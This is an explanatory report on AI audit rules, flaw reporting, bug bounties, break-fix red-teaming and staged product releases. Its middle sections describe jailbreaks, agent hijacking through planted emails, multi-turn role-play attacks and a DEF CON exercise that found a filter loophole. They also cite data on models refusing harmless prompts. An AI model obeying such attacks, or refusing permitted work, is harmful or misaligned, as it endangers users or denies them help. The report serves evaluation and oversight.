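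The audit looks for disparate impact, which here means a difference in how often the tool favours people of different races or genders. If a tool recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the women's rate is 0.75 times the men's. The employer must publish such results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool unless it breaks another discrimination law. Illinois has a more direct rule in its Human Rights Act, which has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to a legal review by Cunningham and Witt (2026).

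Few employers in New York have posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5%. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports in total, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20, the employer can argue that the recruiter makes the decision and post nothing. Outsiders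 then can't tell it apart from an employer that uses no software. The city relied on complaints to find violations, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 over the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

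Better enforcement would not make the audits more informative. The rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two audits of the same tool could be hard to compare. Many employers also don't record applicants' race and gender.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether applicants gained depends on whether recruiters are fairer than the software they replaced, which is uncertain because human decision-makers can also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

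### State laws on auditing advanced AI

Newer rules target the companies that develop the most advanced models, and Illinois has gone furthest. In July 2026 its governor signed SB 315, which requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes. The law sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

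California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. The full text of the first, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026), states this explicitly. A state agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay them market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. If a customer sues a company over harm from its AI, the company can present an audit as evidence, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

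The second law, described on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls meet state law. The state can remove an auditor for misconduct.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the two bills' sponsors announced they would make the bills work together so that auditors would have known standards. The criteria are now due a year before the register. This partly answers the Chamber's objection, but registration and designation are separate, so a company will still be able to hire a registered auditor that has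 never met the criteria.

Both laws are weaker than earlier drafts. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of SB 813 with a commission that would have written minimum standards for AI products and models, plus stricter voluntary ones. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

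A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports the law's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. It also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate AI. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how to license auditors and may consider a bill in 2027.

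### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced in July, would require audits nationwide. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and sort their developers by size. A developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

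Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor could see unredacted records, though the developer could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

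A company could pass that audit with a poor framework. If the framework promises a biology test before each release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place, even if it was too easy to reveal any danger. The bill therefore has the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

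"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions because they would have to weigh benefits such as new medicines against a small and uncertain chance of disaster.

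At least every six months, the organisation would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a critical report. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend use of the model. Companies that broke the audit rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

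The bill also discourages these organisations from being lenient to keep a client. An organisation could lose its licence, and with it all its other clients, if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

The bill is still a proposal. OpenAI said in September that it supported parts of it, the first time the company had backed a federal audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. None of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If the FRONTIER Act passed, states could not impose their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers, so OpenAI and its competitors would face one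 set of audit rules instead of several. Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law among those the act is meant to override.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors without waiting for Congress. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains the accord's four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee makes sure the problems are fixed.

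The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, not xAI, among the six.

All of this is voluntary. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a date, and that the "critical areas" the controls should cover remain undefined. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit didn't start until summer.

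### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding law. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate these models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too.

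The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who needs an audit | What the auditor checks | Who sees the result |
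|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Employers using covered hiring tools | Differences by race and gender | The public |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed into law, mandatory | Major developers | Safety practices | The public, under rules in the law |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed into law, audits optional | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company |
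| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Proposed | Developers above the size limits | Whether they follow their framework | The public, with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Proposed | The biggest developers | Whether their safeguards are adequate | The government and the company |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | Whether internal controls work | A board committee |
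| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories with the most capable models | Systemic risks | The EU's AI Office |

Only Local Law 144 applies to organisations that use a finished product to make decisions about people. The other rules mainly concern advanced models and their developers.

Companies generally choose and pay their own auditors under these rules. The FRONTIER Act would do the most to limit this conflict of interest, through licences that the government could revoke. It is also the only American measure described here under which an auditor's warning could lead the government to suspend a model. The accord leaves repairs to the company's own board.

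### Paperwork and the advantage of size

Critics of mandatory audits can point to New York, where most employers in the 2024 study posted no audit and those that did could continue as before whatever it found. They can also cite the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which says it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An auditor can therefore follow every procedural rule and still approve a dangerous model.

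The newer rules avoid some of New York's mistakes. The FRONTIER Act bases its audit requirement on computing power, revenue and spending, which are harder for a company to dispute than whether software "substantially assists" a recruiter. Supporters also compare AI auditors to accounting firms, which depend on their reputations. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Its collapse shows that failure can ruin an auditor, but the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

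Audits could also favour large firms, because much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. A $5 million audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office answers in a statement that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Developers below the bill's limits would have to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but would not need an audit.

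That protects small companies but misses some dangerous models, since a company can build one without spending $1 billion. The bill would let the government raise the size limits but not lower them, so as training gets cheaper, more companies could build models as capable as today's largest without needing an audit.

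## How a reported problem is confirmed, repaired and retested

Most rules on AI audits leave the provider to decide what to do about a particular failure. The provider first has to confirm that the failure is real, and how quickly it can depends largely on the report.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose a resident complains that a city's benefits chatbot "gets appeal deadlines wrong". The software company can't do much with that. A usable report would give the chatbot's version, the date, the language, the correct deadline and the whole conversation, because earlier messages affect later answers. It would also note that the tester got a wrong date in six of 40 fresh conversations, and that claimants who trust a wrong date could lose their right to appeal.

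In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them they need to know which model and version the person used, how they accessed it and where they were, since laws differ between countries. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. This often gives developers too little information, because people may use the same model on the developer's website or inside another company's product. But long forms discourage people from reporting. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53.

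The number of attempts matters because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. If 6 of 40 answers are wrong, the failure rate is probably between about 7% and 29%. A single wrong answer could come from a fault that appears every time or from one that appears once in 1,000 conversations. The rare fault is more likely if the tester tried hundreds of times and reported only the failure.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays outsiders for reporting certain failures (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time. This keeps staff from investigating flukes, but a handful of attempts can't show whether an attack meets the requirement. An attack that works 40% of the time would still succeed in at least five of ten attempts about 37% of the time. The threshold is also high for this kind of harm, because an attacker who sends the same email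 to 1,000 people needs only a few of their agents to follow its instructions.

### Judging flaw reports at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in judging problem reports, held at DEF CON in August 2024. The 495 participants attacked OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400. To win, they had to show that the product behaved in a way that contradicted its documentation, so the institute first had to write down what the product was for.

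The judges, some of whom worked for the institute, asked whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. They sent most reports back at the first check, usually because the participant had found one more example of a known weakness and the judges wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. Software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the attempts in which the product had behaved well.

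The prizes affected what people submitted. After complaints, the judges offered $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer, annoyed by both the original rule and the change, learned to demonstrate systematic flaws and won $2,350.

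Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that its documentation could be read as supporting this use. The institute rewrote the documentation to exclude this use. The change helps a company deciding whether to build a legal assistant on OLMo, but the model could still give the same bad advice to anyone who hadn't read the documentation.

Judging the reports took expertise in law and chemistry, and sometimes the answer depended on the user's intentions or local customs. A large provider would receive many more reports, and more varied ones. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty programme into a public and a private one.

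### Where to make the repair

Once the provider has confirmed a failure, it has several places to repair it. The speeds below are rough, because companies rarely publish them.

| Repair | Usual speed | Reach | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | Hours or days | One product | Changes answers to unrelated questions |
| Change a setting, data source or software component | Hours or days | One product | Breaks a feature that relied on the old one |
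| Adjust a filter | Days or weeks | Every product that uses the filter | Blocks harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Train the model further | Weeks or months | Every product that adopts the new version | Makes the model refuse harmless requests or perform worse elsewhere |
| Suspend accounts | Minutes or days | The users concerned | Locks out innocent users and testers, while offenders open new accounts |
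| Withdraw the feature | Hours | Everyone who used it | Removes the benefit along with the harm |

The fault may be somewhere testers don't expect. At DEF CON, the judges discovered while reading reports that WildGuard had a looser setting than they had thought. When it detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, so OLMo could still answer. Returning a fixed refusal instead would have prevented this without any training, but it would also have blocked every harmless request that WildGuard flagged by mistake.

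Of the possible repairs, training has the broadest effect on a model and is the hardest to control. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites recent studies in which training models for one aim, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made them worse at others. A provider that needs a quick fix can first block an attack with a filter, then address the underlying weakness when it trains its next model.

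### Why a few clean retests prove little

Suppose the chatbot gave the wrong deadline in 10% of conversations, and the company has rewritten the chatbot's instructions. A tester asks five times and gets five correct answers. If the new instructions had changed nothing, the tester would still get this result 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The tester would need 29 correct answers in a row to bring this chance below 5%, or 149 if the original failure rate was 2%.

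Even 29 correct answers would not show that the fault was gone. A repair that only halved the failure rate, from 10% to 5%, would pass all 29 tests about 23% of the time. The company therefore needs to know the original failure rate to decide how many retests to run, which is another reason for reports to include the number of attempts.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used to repair its small Phi-3 language models. Staff collected examples of safe answers, trained the models on them, ran automated tests and passed the best candidates to the red team. The red team played two kinds of user, one who simply asks for harmful content and one who tries well-known jailbreaks. Its findings guided the next batch of training examples, and the cycle repeated.

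After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to prompts the red team had used. Because the same team's findings had guided the training, this figure probably overstates the protection against attackers who use different methods. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks, but testers could get violent content, fake news and hate speech from it by role-playing over several messages.

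Microsoft also measured refusals with a public set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B), from Meta | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly all the harmful prompts but also 66 of the 250 harmless ones. Microsoft describes this as a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and models that refuse more harmful prompts do tend to refuse more harmless ones. But the trade-off is not the same for every model. Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many harmless ones.

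According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Phi-4 failed 7.3% of Microsoft's internal jailbreak tests, compared with 11.1% for its predecessor, Phi-3-medium. But the failure rate rose from 1.0% to 3.6% on tests that asked the model to continue harmful text. A team that checked only jailbreaks would have missed this increase. Microsoft also changed much else between the two models, so safety training may not be the cause.

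OpenAI's 2026 work with GPT-Red is a newer, more automated version of this cycle, and its measured gain has the same limitation as Microsoft's. OpenAI also uses its models to repair ordinary software. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's "Defense Factory", where engineers use the models to find and reproduce security flaws and test the fixes.

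### Turning findings into permanent tests

After a repair, the provider can keep the inputs that caused the failure and run them on every new version. Software engineers call this regression testing. It catches old faults that return, for instance when a provider replaces a product's underlying model.

A product can pass such tests and still fail on similar inputs, because developers may keep adjusting it until it handles the tested ones. Tests of ordinary requests can also miss weaknesses that appear only under attack. The *AI Index Report* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a standard safety test, but every model tested did worse when the testers used jailbreaks.

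Testers can keep some attacks secret to check whether a repair works beyond the reported examples. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, allows this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Suppose testers send a developer 30 attacks and withhold ten. If the repaired product resists all 30 but fails on four of the ten withheld, the developer has fixed the reported examples but left much of the weakness in place. Withheld attacks become less useful once the developer sees them, so testers then need new ones.

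### Paying outsiders for safety failures

Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies. Of these, 40% paid bounties, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Companies readily accepted reports of access to another customer's data. But only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and only one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations (false statements that models invent) accepted reports of those.

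Google's policy excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason is fair when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but weak when the answer helps that person attack others. The second explains why a company won't promise a complete repair, though a report could still help the company make jailbreaking harder.

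OpenAI has partly reversed its position on paying for safety reports. In 2024, it wrote on its page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, pays for reports of hijacked agents and some other failures. Ordinary jailbreaks remain excluded, and failures outside the listed categories may qualify only if they lead directly to harm and have discrete steps for repair. This rule favours problems that are easy to fix. A tester who found that a model gave worse medical answers in Swahili might earn nothing, because the repair could require months of training.

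Safety reports also earn less, up to $7,500 according to SecurityWeek, whereas the most serious security flaws have earned up to $172,000 with bonuses since November 2026. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI pays extra for high-quality security reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the fault and see when an attacker could exploit it.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded six findings by mid-2026, with a recent average payment of $250. OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. According to the post, the most likely reason for the low number of safety findings is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust, but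 few people may know about the safety programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly. OpenAI does not publish the number of rejected reports, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

Companies pay much more for universal jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information, though only in programmes that people must apply to join. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 and gives participants free access to its latest model and filters. Participants may not describe a jailbreak publicly without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, which stops other experts from checking the repair.

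### Whom to tell, and when to publish

In computer security, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline, which gives the company time to repair it and discourages the company from ignoring the report. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens Anthropic's usual deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. These deadlines apply to software flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's products, not to failures that outsiders find in Claude.

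Coordinating the response to an AI flaw is harder because one weakness may affect many companies. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw that affects both a model's developer and every company using the model. Another speaker, Avijit Ghosh, presented a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure, in which providers would document what their models are for, software would help verify reports, and a formal process would settle disputes. The DEF CON exercise tested this idea.

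Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system meant to reduce repeated paperwork. A tester fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and can send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases. This could help a great deal, because the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. The researchers have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to faster repairs.

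Publishing a flaw before it is fixed can sometimes be safer than waiting. Transluce generally gives developers no more than 60 days to fix a security flaw in a public product. For behavioural flaws, such as poor answers about mental health, it decides case by case and may publish without warning the developer. If no quick repair exists, keeping the flaw secret does little to protect a distressed user, while publishing it might lead that person to choose a safer product. This argument is weaker for a flaw that criminals could exploit.

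### Legal protection for testers

Deliberately provoking harmful output may break the provider's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or explanation. It adds, based on informal discussions among researchers, that fear of suspension or a lawsuit leads some to study less sensitive problems or to share findings only with friends. Those discussions don't show how common such caution is.

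"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two kinds of "safe harbour". The legal kind is a company's promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and the technical kind protects testers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or nonprofits vouch for testers, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Vouching would favour people with connections. An appeal is open to anyone, but the tester loses access while waiting.

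Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for third-party research. In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover tests for bias or harmful answers, and it doesn't stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts.

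Transluce may withhold advance notice from developers that lack a safe harbour or have repeatedly retaliated against testers, which gives companies a practical reason to offer protection. But no company can waive every legal risk. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even if the tester only wants to report them, so FLARE-AI does not accept the material and directs people to the proper authorities.

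### Counting the repairs

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for some safety findings, but neither appeared to publish how many it had received, confirmed and repaired. OpenAI had paid rewards for 409 security flaws, but a company can pay for a report long before it finishes the repair. The DEF CON organisers were more open and published every change to OLMo's documentation, though they only predicted that later versions of the model would benefit from the reports.

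A provider could publish figures on its repairs without revealing any attacks. It would need to state how many findings it confirmed, how many it repaired, how long the repairs took, and how many repairs held up against inputs its developers had not seen. Counts by severity would also help, since a provider could otherwise improve its record by fixing many trivial faults and leaving a few dangerous ones.

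## Releasing a product in stages

Fixing a fault helps only the people who use the product afterwards. Releasing the product in stages can limit how many people the fault reaches before the provider fixes it.

### The parts of a staged release

Before launch, the provider needs to decide who gets access first, what to measure, what result is required to start the next stage, who decides whether to proceed, and how to roll back the release.

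In the invented example of a city's benefits chatbot, the city might start with 200 claimants who have agreed to try it. Caseworkers check every answer against the benefit rules. The release moves to the next stage if at least 98% of the answers are right and the chatbot has not told anyone eligible that they don't qualify. A city official decides whether to move on, because the software company earns more from a wider release. If something goes wrong, the city turns off the chat window and sends people to its telephone line.

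The city should set the 98% threshold before it sees any results, because after a year of work on a chatbot that scores 96%, a team can easily persuade itself that 96% is enough. The city also has to keep the telephone line staffed, since if it has cut those jobs to pay for the chatbot, turning the chatbot off would leave claimants with no help.

Stages can differ in several ways, and a provider can combine them:

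| What changes between stages | Example for the benefits chatbot | What an early stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1% of visitors to the website, then 10%, then everyone | Rare failures, and slow answers when many people use it at once |
| Type of user | Caseworkers, then claimants | Misunderstandings by people who don't know the rules |
| Permitted task | Explaining the rules, then estimating a payment, then filling in the form | Failures in tasks the chatbot may not do yet |
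| Human checking | A caseworker approves each answer, then checks a sample | What happens when nobody corrects a wrong answer in time |

How the provider picks early users affects what it learns. Volunteers are often more comfortable with technology than other people, so a randomly chosen 1% of users gives a better estimate of the failure rate. But people chosen at random have not agreed to try something that may not work.

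A large update can call for a return to an early stage. Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes companies, universities and civil society groups, publishes *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance advises developers to revisit its recommendations as a release progresses and to repeat their checks after a significant update, such as connecting a model to live databases. If the benefits chatbot gained access to claimants' files, developers could tell little from its earlier results about whether it keeps those files private.

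### How many failures each stage produces

Suppose a product fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000 and, once fully released, will have 10 million conversations a day. The formula for the chance of seeing a failure at least once, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives these results:

| Stage | Conversations | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
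| Release to 1% of users, one day | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Release to 1% of users, three days | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| Full release, one day | 10 million | 100 | Nearly 100% |

The test before launch will almost certainly miss the failure, but it will probably occur within a day of releasing the product to 1% of users, when the other 99% can't yet be affected.

But the provider can learn from a failure only if someone notices it. If users report only one in 20 of these failures, a provider that keeps the release at 1% of users for a week has about a 30% chance of getting even one report. Some failures also take more than a week to notice. A claimant who gets the wrong appeal deadline may find out a month later, when the city rejects her appeal. The provider therefore has to decide how long each stage lasts as well as how many people it includes.

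A small stage helps mainly by limiting the failures that occur while the provider repairs a problem. Suppose the provider notices the problem after ten failures, whatever the size of the release, and needs three days to fix it. At 1%, the ten failures take about ten days to build up, and about three more occur during the repair. At full release, the first ten take less than two and a half hours, and another 300 occur during the repair. Turning the feature off within an hour would cut those 300 to about four, so being able to withdraw a feature quickly can offset some of the risk of a large release.

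### Nolla Health in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, provide health information and upload photos of their faces. The AI may prescribe only approved topical treatments and cannot treat children or severe acne.

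*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician review in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For about the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, on a daily basis. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

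The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule. Two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, later reviews are weekly, and the final stage has monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. With weekly reviews, a patient could use the wrong treatment for a week instead of a day before a physician sees it. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its final proposal, so the proposal determines which schedule applies.

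#### What opens the next stage

According to the state, a company can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a clinician, for example because the patient is pregnant. If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription.

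Few pilots have such clear rules for moving forward and back. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations, but if they would change 4% of its prescriptions, about 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage would get one that a clinician would have changed. Most such mistakes should be mild with a skin cream, so acne is a sensible place to start.

The agreement rate can also be misleadingly high if physicians see the AI's choice first and approve anything reasonable. Asking them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's would be a stricter test. Physicians disagree among themselves, so 95% is hard to judge without knowing how often two of them would choose the same treatment. In an earlier pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to a State of Utah presentation.

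How reliably the rule on hard stops detects missed cases depends on how many patients should trigger one. If only five of the first 100 patients should, and the AI catches all five, it could still be missing as many as 45% of such cases (the 95% upper bound). Testers could get more cases without putting anyone at risk by adding invented patients who should trigger each rule.

#### Earlier pilots and the state's own checks

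Utah had already changed the threshold in a pilot run by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter checking after 250 prescriptions in total. Its list had nearly 200 drugs, so that averaged little more than one prescription per drug, and a few common drugs could have accounted for nearly all 250. Doctronic now has to reach 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, and the state has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

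Physicians had objected to this pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office in April, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The office says it has met with the board to work through its concerns, and the board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

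In a third pilot, Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each one before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement between the AI and the physician, which allows at most four disagreements. For the next 1,000, it requires more than 99%, or at most nine disagreements. The higher standard makes sense because physicians review these requests after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy.

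Companies in these pilots report their own results to the state every month. Utah says that it checks the key figures and that outside auditors review records with patients' identities removed. Sara Gerke, a law professor, points out that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah responds that its pilots do not interfere with federal regulators, but this does not answer whether the AI needs federal review.

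### GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) spent about two and a half years moving GOV.UK Chat from small trials to a public release. The chatbot uses official guidance to answer questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) presents the first trials as part of a series of experiments. GDS tested the chatbot with a few people inside government, then with about 1,000 people in a private pilot. Nearly 70% of pilot users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*.

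Two public pilots followed, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and users' trust, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that accuracy rose from 76% in an early test to 90%. If the questions were about equally hard each time, that is a large improvement, since the share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%.

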